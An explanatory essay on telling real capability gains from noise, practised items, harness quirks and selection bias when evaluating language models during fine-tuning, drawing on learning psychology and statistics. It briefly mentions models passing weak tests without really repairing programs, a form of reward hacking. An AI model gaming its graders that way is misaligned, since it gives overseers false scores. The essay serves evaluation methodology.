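# Judging from evaluations during fine-tuning whether a model has acquired a stable capability

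## What is being judged: performance, practice and capability

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers fine-tune models to make them follow instructions, write better code, handle tools or refuse certain requests. They evaluate the model at intervals during a run and use the scores to decide whether to continue, which version to keep, and whether that version is good enough to sell or safe enough to release. These scores are hard to interpret because fine-tuning gives the model practice on the same kind of task that the evaluation tests. A higher score may reflect a skill that will survive the next stage of training and work in somebody else's software, but it may also reflect luck or familiarity with the test.

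Suppose a team trains a model on coding tasks, each consisting of a program with a bug, a description of what goes wrong, and automatic tests that the repaired program has to pass. The model repairs 20% of the programs before training and 70% at the end. What does the rise establish?

The two scores show only that one saved copy of the model passed the tests more often than an earlier copy did, on these tasks and with this software around it. The team wants to conclude that the model has become better at repairing programs, that it will repair programs it has never seen, and that it will still do so after another team trains it on something else. Any of these conclusions could be false even if both scores are correct.

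### The parts of a training run

Fine-tuning comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers supplied by people or another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The coding team uses RL. The model writes several repairs for each bug, the tests run on every repair, and an update shifts the model towards the repairs that passed. The update doesn't depend on why a repair passed, so a bad repair that passes weak tests is reinforced as much as a correct one. If only a full pass earns a reward, a task that the model never passes contributes nothing to the update. This kind of RL therefore mostly reinforces things the model can already do occasionally.

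The base model is the model before the run, even if it had a lot of training before that. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. Handoff is when the run ends and the model passes to its next stage of training or to its users.

A model's score also depends on the grader and the harness. The grader determines whether an attempt succeeded; here it is the set of automatic tests, but elsewhere it may be another model or a person. The harness is the rest of the software around the model: the prompt format, the tools, the handling of memory, and the limits on time and length. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses similar terms and also calls each attempt at a task a "trial". Anthropic's engineers run several trials per task because a model's output varies between runs.

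That variation makes a bare "success rate" ambiguous, so evaluators use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. If a model solves some task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A companion measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is pᵏ. Anthropic points out that the two measures are equal at k = 1 and have moved to opposite ends by k = 10, one near 100% and the other near 0%. This is right for a middling p that is the same on every task. It isn't right in general, because a score is an average over tasks, and very different models can have the same average:

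| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 20% of the time | 20% | 89% | about 0% |
| Always solves a fifth of the tasks, never the others | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Solves every task 70% of the time | 70% | over 99.9% | 3% |
| Always solves 70% of the tasks, never the others | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Pass@1 alone doesn't show how the coding model improved. It may have gone from solving every task occasionally to solving every task usually, which would make it more reliable at tasks it could already solve. Or it may have gone from solving a fifth of the tasks to solving 70% of them, which would mean it can now solve tasks it couldn't before.

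### Learning and performance in people

Psychologists who study human training have dealt with the gap between practice scores and skill for about a century. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) review the evidence to that date in *Learning Versus Performance*. They define performance as what can be observed and measured during or right after practice, which fluctuates with temporary conditions. They define learning as the relatively permanent change that supports long-term retention and transfer, meaning the ability to do the task later and in other circumstances. They call performance during training an unreliable index of learning, since it can overstate or understate how much someone has learned.

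*New Conceptualizations of Practice* (Schmidt and Bjork, 1992) describes a good example of practice that looks better than it is, from an experiment by Landauer and Bjork (1978). Subjects had to learn the names of invented people. They saw each name once and then had to recall it three times, with half of the name as a cue. For some names, the three tests came one right after another. For others, four or five other items came between tests. After practice, the subjects did a distracting task for 30 minutes and then took a final test on all the names.

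Back-to-back testing gave about 95% correct during practice and 33% at the end. With four or five items in between, subjects got about 43% in practice and 41% at the end. Presumably most of the correct answers in back-to-back practice came from subjects who still had the name in mind from a few seconds earlier. Someone choosing a training method from the practice scores would have preferred back-to-back testing by 52 points, even though it gave the worse final result. The best final result, 48%, came from a schedule in which the gaps grew from test to test.

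The same reversal occurs for transfer. In a 1984 experiment by Catalano and Kleiner, which Schmidt and Bjork also describe, people tried to press a button just as a simulated moving object reached a certain point. One group practised at a single speed, the other at 5, 7, 9 and 11 miles per hour. The single-speed group did better in practice, with an average error of 38 milliseconds against 52. At speeds that nobody had practised (1, 3, 13 and 15 miles per hour), the four-speed group was more accurate.

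The advantage of varied practice can't come only from its resemblance to a varied test. Kerr and Booth (1978) had eight-year-olds throw beanbags at a target. One group practised only from 3 feet and another from 2 and 4 feet. On a final test from 3 feet, the second group did better, even though only the first had practised from that distance.

School mathematics is closer to coding. In *The shuffling of mathematics problems improves learning*, Rohrer and Taylor (2007) compared practice sets sorted by type of problem with shuffled ones. In one experiment, students found the volumes of four kinds of solid. Those given sorted problems solved more of them during practice, but those given shuffled problems did far better a week later. This is plausibly because sorted practice doesn't require students to work out which method applies. RL on one narrow type of bug might not require a model to do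 so either.

A low practice score is not in itself a good sign. Schmidt and Bjork mention added tasks that hurt both practice and retention, and they note that after very little practice, the group drilled on one task at a time remembers better. The lesson is only that we cannot infer the later result from the practice curve.

Performance during practice can also fail to show learning that has taken place. In what Soderstrom and Bjork treat as the classic demonstration, Tolman and Honzik (1930) put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and the third found it only from day 11 onwards. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the group that never found food. Once the food appeared, its errors dropped at once to about the level of the group that had always found it. These rats had therefore learnt the maze during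 the first ten days.

Like the rats during those ten days, a model can have a latent capability, an ability that it does not show under ordinary testing. Elicitation means getting a model to show such an ability, through a better prompt, more attempts or a little training. If the coding model resembled the rats, the 20% at the start was an underestimate, and the RL run, like the food, brought out an ability that was already there.

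### Where models differ from people

The comparison is loose in ways that matter for test design, mainly in how it treats time. *Assessing Our Own Competence* (Bjork, 1999) sets out a theory of memory in which a skill has a storage strength (how well the person has learnt it) and a retrieval strength (how easily the person can access it now), and disuse lowers the retrieval strength. Disuse does not change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint that has sat on a disk for a year behaves as it did when it was saved, provided that the software around it is the same, so a delay of 30 minutes or ten days would not test retention. Further training does change the weights, and many models get more of it after any given run. A retention test for a model therefore repeats the original test after further training on something else, which takes the place of the psychologist's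 delay.

Findings about human practice may not carry over to models. People who keep practising after they have mastered something remember it better: in Krueger's 1929 experiment, subjects who studied word lists for twice as many trials as they needed recalled more of the words up to 28 days later. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) presents evidence of nearly the opposite in models, where drilling on repeated solutions barely changes the score at handoff and makes the later drop in score larger.

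Another difference, which helps the evaluator, is that people learn from being tested, while a checkpoint stays the same unless the team feeds the results back into training. In a second experiment by Landauer and Bjork, subjects retained 66% of names they had seen once and then recalled on four tests at widening intervals, compared with 58% of names they had seen five times. A team can also copy a checkpoint, test one copy under ten different harnesses and train another on poetry, whereas psychologists often have to find a new group of subjects for each condition.

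Models do show a gap between practised and usable skill. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) covers models that learnt new rules from training answers they had generated themselves. One version had only a sheet to work from when it produced those answers, while the other had a worked solution. After training, both versions scored 87.5% on the practised operation with new values, so a team that tested only that operation would have seen no difference between them. But when they had to apply rules one after another, the sheet-only version scored 58.3% and the worked-solution version 23.6%. Some of this gap came from differences in how much training each version had received. With roughly equal amounts, it shrank to 16.3 points, and in a second pair of models to 6.2 points, which did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance. The size of the effect at equal training is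 therefore uncertain.

### What it is to have a capability

"Capability" is the usual word for what underlies a model's performance, and it needs a definition before anyone can test for it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) reach their definition by working through simpler ones that fail.

A single success is clearly not enough to show that a model has a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every next word at random. It has some chance of answering any question correctly, though it can do hardly anything. So the success has to be reliable. However, the same model does better or worse with different prompts, and it seems odd to say that its abilities come and go with the wording. That suggests defining a capability as reliable success under *some* set of conditions, which they take to be the working definition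 among people in machine learning.

They think it is still too generous, since a model can succeed reliably for the wrong reason. A man who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake may have already seen all of them with their labels. Similarly, a model told to answer 57 to whatever comes next will give the correct sum of 23 and 34 without adding them.

Harding and Sharadin's own proposal is that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried. More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions (prompt format, sampling method, tools and so on) under which, across the relevant questions, the model's output reliably succeeds whenever it is best explained as directed at the task. "Trying" here implies nothing about wants or intentions. They offer a behavioural test for it: the output should change when a relevant part of the input changes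 and stay the same when an irrelevant part changes. A model that is adding will give a different answer if 24 replaces 23, but the same answer if the word "plus" replaces the sign. The model instructed to answer 57 fails the test because it still answers 57 when 24 replaces 23.

This definition is useful for fine-tuning because it separates how often a model tries from how often it succeeds when it tries. Suppose that the base model in the coding case produced a repair on only 25% of the tasks and wrote a helpful essay about the bug on the others, and that 80% of its repairs worked. Its score is then 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. If training raises the share of tasks with a repair to 87.5% and 80% of the repairs still work, the score becomes 0.875 × 0.8 = 70%. The whole rise comes from the model attempting more repairs, so on this definition its ability has not changed. One would have to check that the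 tasks it attempted at first weren't just the easy ones.

Harding and Sharadin think that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward, mostly discourages models from using harmful abilities rather than removing them. A trained model seldom tries to produce hate speech, for example, but it still could. They also see a problem with their own account. If training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try, most people would say the ability was gone, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest fixing this by requiring that the action be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has some real probability of taking it.

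#### A model that succeeds with one prompt format

Suppose the coding model repairs 70% of programs when the prompt has exactly the same layout as the training prompts, but 5% with each of nine other layouts that contain the same information. Does it have the capability?

Under the main definition, a model that repairs programs in only one prompt layout can still have the capability. The definition requires only that the model succeed when it tries under some conditions, and the layout is one of those conditions. The behavioural test suggests otherwise. Changing the layout is irrelevant to the task, yet it changes the output, so the model seems to have been doing something that coincides with repairing programs under one layout, rather than trying to repair them. The verdict depends on whether one treats the layout as a condition to hold fixed or as a detail to vary.

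Harding and Sharadin present their test as only one way to spell out the definition, and they limit it to changes the model could encounter in deployment. This suggests a reasonable approach, which is to hold the layout fixed and vary the variable names, the position of the bug and the bug itself. If the model adjusts its repairs to the changes that matter and not to the others, it can repair programs in the generic sense, meaning under some conditions. In a particular deployment, it can do so if the company's software always produces that layout, but not if the software always produces one of the other nine.

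*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present when average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under minor rewording. This definition leads to a different verdict. The coding model averages (70 + 9 × 5) / 10 = 11.5% over the ten layouts. If the base model scored 20% with every layout, training lowered the average. By this definition, the ability is at best latent, meaning that the right prompt can bring it out.

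Both definitions are valid, but one requires the model to succeed in only one setting, while the other uses its average performance across settings. A good deal of argument about what a model can "really" do arises because people don't say which definition they mean.

Both definitions also leave open how much success is enough. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) groups tasks by the model's chance of success. A task counts as practically impossible below a vanishingly small threshold and as reliably solvable above a higher one, which is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Someone has to choose both the higher threshold, which can be any number above 0 and up to 1, and the tasks. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) identifies a capability with a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items rather than with a benchmark's name or a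 single item, since one failure may come from an ambiguous question or a grader that misread the answer.

### A claim that can fail

The team has to specify five things before a test can refute the claim that the model can now repair programs.

1. The task family. The description should be good enough that a stranger could write new tasks from it. "Bugs in Python programs of up to 300 lines" will do, "coding" won't.
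2. The success rate, as a number with a measure attached, for example a pass@1 of at least 60%.
3. The range of settings. This covers prompt formats, tools and harnesses, and also whether the rate has to hold in every setting or only on average. The ten layouts show how much hangs on that.
4. The later training that the ability has to survive. If the model goes straight to users at handoff this may be none. Otherwise it should resemble whatever the next team intends to do.
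5. The effort allowed: the number of attempts, the number of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), and the work that evaluators may put into finding a good prompt. In *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, the worked-solution models used 2.6 times as many tokens for each success at combining rules, which an accuracy figure alone would not have revealed.

For the coding model, the claim might be that at handoff it repairs at least 60% of new bugs at the first attempt in each of three named harnesses, and still repairs at least 55% after one round of instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good responses). The bugs would be in Python programs of up to 300 lines, from projects absent from the training data. The model would use no more than 20,000 tokens per attempt and get no hints.

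A score of 70% on practised tasks has no bearing on this claim. A clear score of 48% in one of the three harnesses refutes it, even if the model scores 75% in the other two.

The team has to settle the five parts before the test, because afterwards there will always be a reason to change them. For example, the harness with the bad result may have had an odd configuration, or the projects where the model failed may not have been typical. Sometimes the reason will be true, and then the team should repair the harness and run the test again on new tasks. Harding and Sharadin likewise want evaluators to register their test of whether a model is trying in advance. Even if the claim is refuted, the model may have gained something. It may well be able to repair programs in two harnesses out of three, but that is a new claim and has to be tested on new tasks.

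### Product decisions and safety decisions

The success rate a team should require depends on the decision it has to make. Someone who buys a bug-fixing tool wants it to fix the bug, preferably on the first try, so pass@1 is the natural measure. For a customer with ten jobs that all have to work, the stricter pass^10 is better. If each job has a 70% chance of success, all ten succeed about 3% of the time. That rises to 60% when each job has a 95% chance, and to 90% when each has a 99% chance.

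If the ability in question is breaking into computer systems, a much lower rate can matter. An attacker who can retry with little effort and can see when an attempt has worked needs only one success. At 1% per attempt, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five hundred give more than 99%. Harding and Sharadin argue that the threshold for reliability depends on the capability, and that for some harmful capabilities, such as hate speech, any situation in which the model does it may be a concern. Retries help much less if the first failure sets off an alarm, and not at all if the 1% is an average over targets, where the model always breaks into one in a hundred and never into the rest.

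Product and safety teams also need different evidence. A product team wants to show that the model can do something, so success in the product's settings is enough. A safety team often wants to show that the model cannot do something, which on Harding and Sharadin's definition is a claim about every possible set of conditions. Anyone can test only a few of these, so one low score under one prompt is weak evidence. The team therefore has to test the model with many prompts and many attempts, and perhaps after a short training run, because a model that succeeds after very little fine-tuning probably had the ability already. A perfect output filter would stop the product from delivering anything harmful, but the model would keep its generic ability.

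The product team risks mistaking a temporary high score, like the 95% from back-to-back name tests, for a stable capability, while the safety team risks missing a capability that the model has but doesn't show, like the rat's knowledge of the maze after ten days of wandering.

### Six other reasons for a rising score

A stable new capability is one explanation of the coding model's rise from 20% to 70%. It has at least six rivals:

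- Chance: the two checkpoints are equally good, and luck in the sampling of tasks and answers produced the difference.
- Practised items: the model has learnt the answers to tasks from its training, or to near copies of them, and does no better on new ones.
- A familiar setting: the model can repair new programs, but only with the prompt format, tools and limits of the training run.
- An exploited grader: the model's attempts pass the tests without repairing the program.
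- Fragility: the ability is present at handoff and disappears when somebody trains the model further.
- Prior ability: the base model could already do all this, as a high pass@k at large k might suggest, and the run only made it happen more often.

Several of these can contribute to a 50-point rise at once, and none of them requires anything that looks like cheating. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case from Buleandra, who works on Anthropic's Applied AI team. A newer model habitually added LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries. This is usually a reasonable way to keep a query manageable, but in this evaluation it also happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Much of the apparent improvement disappeared when Buleandra fixed the defect.

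## Separating a real change from chance between checkpoints

Chance can't explain a rise from 20% to 70% on a test of reasonable size. With 200 bugs and one attempt at each, chance typically shifts the difference between two such scores by about 4 points, and the coding team's scores rose by 50. Chance is harder to rule out later in the run, when the team has to choose between a checkpoint at 66% and one at 70%, or decide whether the last week of training had any effect.

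### Items, answers and training runs

Two equally good checkpoints can get different scores for several reasons. The test includes only some of the possible bugs, and a different selection might have favored the other checkpoint. The model's answers are sampled randomly, so the same checkpoint may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. Each checkpoint also comes from a single training run, in which a random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) determined the order of the examples and, in RL, the attempts the model made.

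The variances from the first two sources, item noise and answer noise, add up to the total variance of a score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the term data variance for the part that comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance for the part that comes from the model giving different answers to the same question.

The two models described earlier both score 70%, one by solving every task 70% of the time and the other by always solving the same 70% of the tasks. The variance per task is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both, so on 200 tasks both scores have a standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) of √(0.21/200), or 3.2 points. For the first model, this is all answer noise, which the team will see if it reruns the test. For the second, it is all item noise, so rerunning the test will always give the same score, though a different set of 200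 tasks might have given 67% or 73%.

A smooth training curve is weak evidence of a precise measurement. As Wang points out, such a curve comes from repeatedly testing on the same questions, so it doesn't show item noise. Item noise matters unless the claim is about those exact questions, as in a driving test with a published question list.

### Comparing checkpoints item by item

Some bugs are harder than others for every checkpoint. The team can largely cancel this variation by testing both checkpoints on the same 200 bugs, but only if it compares their scores bug by bug. If dᵢ is the later checkpoint's score on bug i minus the earlier one's, the standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √n, where n is the number of bugs.

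With one attempt per bug, each dᵢ is 1, 0 or −1. Suppose that the later checkpoint solves g bugs that the earlier one failed, and fails l bugs that the earlier one solved. The average difference is (g − l)/n, and its standard error is

√(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n.

Bugs on which the two checkpoints agree don't appear in g or l at all. This is why the same pair of scores, 66% and 70%, can be good or poor evidence of improvement:

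| Analysis | Bugs gained | Bugs lost | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, many changes | 22 | 14 | 4 points | 3.0 points | 1.3 |
| Paired, few changes | 9 | 1 | 4 points | 1.6 points | 2.6 |
| Unpaired | ignored | ignored | 4 points | 4.7 points | 0.9 |

By convention, a ratio above 1.96 counts as significant, because two equally good checkpoints would produce a ratio at least that far from zero only 5% of the time. The formula is rough when few bugs change, but counting the possible outcomes directly gives a similar answer for the second row, since ten fair coin tosses split 9 to 1 or more unevenly about 2% of the time.

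*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports how many problems each base model solved that its fine-tuned version did not, which is enough to calculate the standard error of the change in score. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fine-tuning raised OpenR1-Qwen-7B from 83.0% to 89.8%. It lost 19 problems and gained 53, a difference of 6.8 points with a standard error of 1.7. Still-1.5B rose from 82.0% to 83.8%, losing 25 problems and gaining 34. Its gain of 1.8 points has a standard error of 1.5, so it could easily be due to chance.

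Pairing removes much of the item noise, and repeated attempts remove answer noise. With K attempts per item from each checkpoint, the squared standard error of the difference is

(V_item + V_answer / K) / n,

where V_item measures how much the true difference in solve rates varies between items, and V_answer is the variance from random answers. More attempts shrink only the second term. Adding items shrinks both, but new items are usually more expensive than new attempts.

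Wang illustrates the effect of pairing and averaging with HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison with one attempt per problem needs a difference of 11 points for significance. Either pairing or averaging over attempts lowers this to 8 points. Using both lowers it to between 2 and 4, because neither removes much of the noise that the other removes. Across many benchmarks, Wang finds that most of the noise left after pairing is usually answer noise.

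In another of Wang's examples, two training runs start from the same checkpoint, and one stays ahead of the other throughout on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from real software projects. With one attempt per bug, the paired ratio is only 1.7. It rises to 3.5 when each bug's result is averaged over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging takes little extra work if a team has already tested all five, but the result describes a stretch of training rather than a single checkpoint, and the method works only if the model's skill hardly changes over that stretch.

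Readers of someone else's results usually don't have the item-by-item data, but they can use Wang's rule of thumb that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error with one attempt per item is close to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. For 200 tasks and a score of 70% this is 3.2 points, so I would give little weight to a published difference below about 6 points.

### How noisy small tests are

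Much of the published evidence on RL comes from tests far smaller than this. AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, has 30 items, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on it 20 times each, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points over their tests. Thirty independent problems can't produce a standard deviation much above 9 points, so the upper figure is presumably the spread between the best and worst runs. Even so, a single run is nearly useless for comparing similar models, and they recommend at least ten.

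Averaged over ten runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Open-RS2, trained from it by RL, scored 31.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.7. The 2.6-point difference has a standard error of √(4.8² + 7.7²)/√10, or 2.9 points, so it is not evidence of improvement. DeepScaleR, also trained from the DeepSeek model by RL, scored 37.0%. Its 8.3-point gain is about 3.2 standard errors, and it gained 8.0 points on AIME 2025 too.

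One of their charts shows the reported gains falling within the spread of single runs of the base model. That is a good reason to distrust a single run, but a gain averaged over ten runs can be smaller than that spread and still be real, as DeepScaleR's appears to be. All of these standard errors measure only the variation in answers to 30 particular problems.

Hardware can also affect scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. A team that tests two checkpoints on different clusters may therefore mistake a difference between the clusters for a change in the model.

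### When the model never succeeds

The usual standard error formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero when a model fails every attempt (p = 0), which wrongly implies certainty that the model could never succeed.

When every attempt fails, the right quantity to calculate is the highest success rate that would not make this result surprising. If the rate is p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At 95% confidence, the rate could therefore be as high as 10% after 30 failures in a row, 3% after 100, and 1% after 300.

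In results from Hochlehnert and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 0.0% on AIME 2024 in all ten runs, a total of 300 attempts. After RL, it scored 0.3%, or one success in 300. This difference doesn't show that RL created a new ability, because the base model's average rate on those problems could have been as high as 1%, three times the rate observed after training.

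In a safety test, a hundred failures in a row don't rule out a success rate of 1%, which can be enough for an attacker who is free to retry.

A bound on the success rate applies only to the population from which the attempts were independently drawn. If a model fails all 30 attempts on each of ten targets, the 300 failures bound its average success rate on *those ten targets* at about 1%, but they provide much less evidence about other targets. A random sample of ten has more than a 5% chance of including no targets the model can reliably break into, as long as such targets make up less than 26% of the total. The bound also holds only for the prompt and harness used in the test.

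### What another training run would give

The paired standard error treats the two checkpoints as fixed. The coding team can use it to judge whether one is better than the other, which is all they need to choose between them. It doesn't account for variation between training runs, so it can't show whether the same training method would produce an equally good model a second time.

Suppose the true success rates of repeat runs of one method have a standard deviation of 2 points. If a team compares two methods with one run each, variation between seeds alone gives the difference a standard error of 2 × √2 = 2.8 points. Adding test items doesn't reduce this error. With m runs per method, the standard error falls to 2 × √(2/m), or 1.3 points for five runs each. A team with only one run per method can't estimate the standard deviation between runs.

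Repeated training runs take a lot of compute, so researchers look for substitutes. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights, and another ten that differed only in the order of the training data. The benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these models were mostly the same ones whose scores varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). They therefore propose using the variation between checkpoints as an indicator of noise, since it requires only one run. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, scores from the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model covered a range of 1.7 points.

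I would use this to find noisy benchmarks, but not to put an error bar on a fine-tuning run. The two kinds of noise are correlated across benchmarks, but they may differ in size. The models were also still in pretraining, where the data don't depend on what the model does. An RL run partly generates its own data, so an early chance difference may have larger effects.

Direct measurements for fine-tuning exist, but they are narrow. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Onda, Bailey and Farrell, 2026) reports five seeds for each of three training methods on a model that matches photographs to text. On a test of 200 kinds of bird, all 15 runs matched between 91.9% and 92.2% of photographs to the right text, a spread of only 0.3 points. However, the runs used older training recipes and were tested only on the practised task. Runs that agree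 this closely on that task could still differ by much more on tasks that weren't practised.

### The best of ten checkpoints

Developers often test several checkpoints and keep the one with the highest score. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but it is a mistake to report that score as the model's success rate.

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, roughly normal noise with standard deviation s. If Φ(t) is the chance that a single score falls below a level t standard deviations above the true rate, the chance that all ten do is Φ(t)¹⁰. This gives the distribution of the highest score, which exceeds the true rate by 1.54s on average. This bias is 0.56s for two checkpoints, 1.16s for five and 1.87s for twenty.

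If the coding team's last ten checkpoints all have a true rate of 66%, and answer noise gives each score a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 70% on average. So the 4-point gain described at the start of this section might come entirely from picking the best of ten noisy scores.

On small tests, the bias from picking the best score can be large enough to be mistaken for a research result. The base model that scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. If ten copies of it were tested once each, the best score would be about 36%, nearly what DeepScaleR achieved through training. Averaging ten runs for each copy would cut the bias from 7.4 points to 2.3.

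In practice some checkpoints really are better than others, so choosing the highest-scoring one helps somewhat. If the true differences between checkpoints are as large as the noise, about half of the top checkpoint's lead over the average is real. If both have a standard deviation of 3 points, the top checkpoint of ten would score about 6.5 points above the average and actually be about 3.3 points better.

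The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of items and report its score on another. The team splits 400 held-out bugs into two sets of 200, picks the checkpoint that scores best on the first, and tests it and the base model on the second. Luck on the first set doesn't affect the scores on the second. Fresh attempts at the same bugs would be only a partial remedy, because they would remove the effect of lucky answers but not of a chance fit between the checkpoint and those bugs. The second set works only once, because if the team dislikes the result and tests another checkpoint on it, the team has started using that set to choose. The same applies to picking the best of ten prompts.

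A team that can't spare the items can fix the choice in advance, e.g. by always keeping the last checkpoint.

### Do models forget what they solved earlier in the run?

Li and colleagues go further than taking the highest score over a run by counting every question that *any* checkpoint solved. They trained each of three Qwen2.5 models once with RL and once with SFT on 4,000 mathematics problems, and saved eight checkpoints per run. They tested every checkpoint with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, so each checkpoint gives a single answer to each question.

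Their Ever Correct Score is the share of questions that at least one of the eight checkpoints answered correctly. Their Temporal Forgetting Score is the share that some checkpoint answered correctly and the last one got wrong, which is the Ever Correct Score minus the final score. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after RL, with a last column computed from the others:

| Benchmark | Final score | Ever correct | Forgetting score | Share of final errors |
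|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 39.7% | 58.7% | 19.0% | 32% |
| MATH-500 | 73.8% | 89.6% | 15.8% | 60% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.8% | 74.7% | 40.9% | 62% |
| AMC | 47.5% | 77.5% | 30.0% | 57% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 23.4% | 16.7% | 18% |

Over all six runs on the first three benchmarks, the forgetting score ranges from 6.4% to 56.1%. The paper defines this score as a share of all questions, although its abstract calls it a share of "final errors". As a share of final errors, the range would be about 17% to 75%.

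Either way, the gap may overstate how much the models learnt and then lost. The Ever Correct Score cannot fall as checkpoints are added, so some gap would appear even if nothing was lost. We therefore need to estimate how large that gap would be.

GPQA Diamond consists of science questions with four options each. A model that guessed at random, independently at each of eight checkpoints, would answer about 90% of the questions (1 − 0.75⁸) correctly at least once. Its final score would be about 25%, giving a forgetting score of about 65%. The observed 74.7% is below the 90% expected from guessing, so on its own it is not evidence of lost skill. Some models scored worse than guessing. Qwen2.5-1.5B finished at 13.1% after SFT, presumably because it often failed to give a readable choice, so some of its changes between right and wrong may come from changes in format.

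Guessing is less of a worry on OlympiadBench, where the model has to produce the answer itself, but borderline questions have a similar effect. A model could always solve 32.4% of the questions, solve another 29.2% a quarter of the time, and never solve the rest, with no change between checkpoints. Its expected final score would be 39.7% and its expected Ever Correct Score would be 58.7%, exactly as observed. Greedy decoding doesn't rule this out. It makes one checkpoint repeat its own answers, but a small change in the weights can tip a borderline answer either way. Wang calls low-temperature sampling brittle for this reason, since it removes the noise only for exactly the same model. Li and colleagues also found that many questions switched back and forth between right and wrong during training, as borderline questions would.

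Their second experiment is much better evidence. They sampled 64 answers per problem with ordinary random sampling, and compared taking all 64 from the last checkpoint with taking eight from each of the eight checkpoints. If checkpoint j solves a problem with probability rⱼ, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − r₈)⁶⁴ in the first case and 1 − [(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r₈)]⁸ in the second. These are equal when all the rⱼ are equal, so spreading the attempts gives no advantage on borderline questions with constant solve rates. It can help only if earlier checkpoints were better than the last one on some problems.

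Spreading the attempts across checkpoints, instead of taking them all from the last one, raised scores by over 19 points on AIME 2024, over 13 on AMC and over 4 on AIME 2025. With majority voting, which counts the most common of the 64 answers, the AIME 2024 score rose from 13% to above 21%. So the last checkpoint had probably become worse at some problems that earlier checkpoints could sometimes solve.

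I would not conclude much more than that, because 19 points on AIME 2024 are about six problems out of 30, from one training run of one model, and the 4 points on AIME 2025 are little more than one problem. A recovered problem also needn't reflect a robust skill. If a single early checkpoint solved a problem 10% of the time and the others never did, at least one of its eight attempts would succeed 57% of the time. The last checkpoint's score is noisy as well, because a problem that it solves 1% of the time has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts.

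A team that suspects forgetting can test for it by taking the problems that an earlier checkpoint solved and the last one failed, then sampling, say, 50 *new* answers to each problem from each checkpoint. If the earlier successes were luck, the two checkpoints will now do about equally well.

### A peak that later training loses

A model can also get worse at one thing while the score the team is watching improves. To look for this, Onda and colleagues fine-tuned six vision-language models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with four kinds of training text, and tested each model at 11 points in the run. In one test, the model matched a photograph to the name of its category. In another, it matched the photograph to a description without the name, such as a list of a bird's colours and markings. They used only the name test to choose which checkpoint to deploy.

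On descriptions of birds and butterflies from other datasets, performance peaked before the deployed checkpoint in 65 of 72 cases, or 90%. The deployed checkpoint was the last of 11 in every run. If performance had been flat, with only noise between checkpoints, the highest score would have come before the last checkpoint in 10 cases out of 11, or 91%. The count therefore shows that these skills mostly didn't keep rising to the end, but it doesn't show that they fell or that training went on too long.

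The size of the drops is more informative. In 54 of the 65 cases, the model's score fell by more than half a point between the peak and deployment, and the median drop was between 1.2 and 1.7 points, depending on the training text. The peak is biased upwards because it is the best of 11 scores on the same photographs. Noise of roughly 0.7 to 1 point per checkpoint could produce drops of this size even if the model's true accuracy never changed. Repeat evaluations of one checkpoint on ImageNet differed by only about 0.18 points, which suggests that many of the declines are real. But repeat evaluations don't capture the fluctuations that training itself causes between checkpoints, and each case is a single run.

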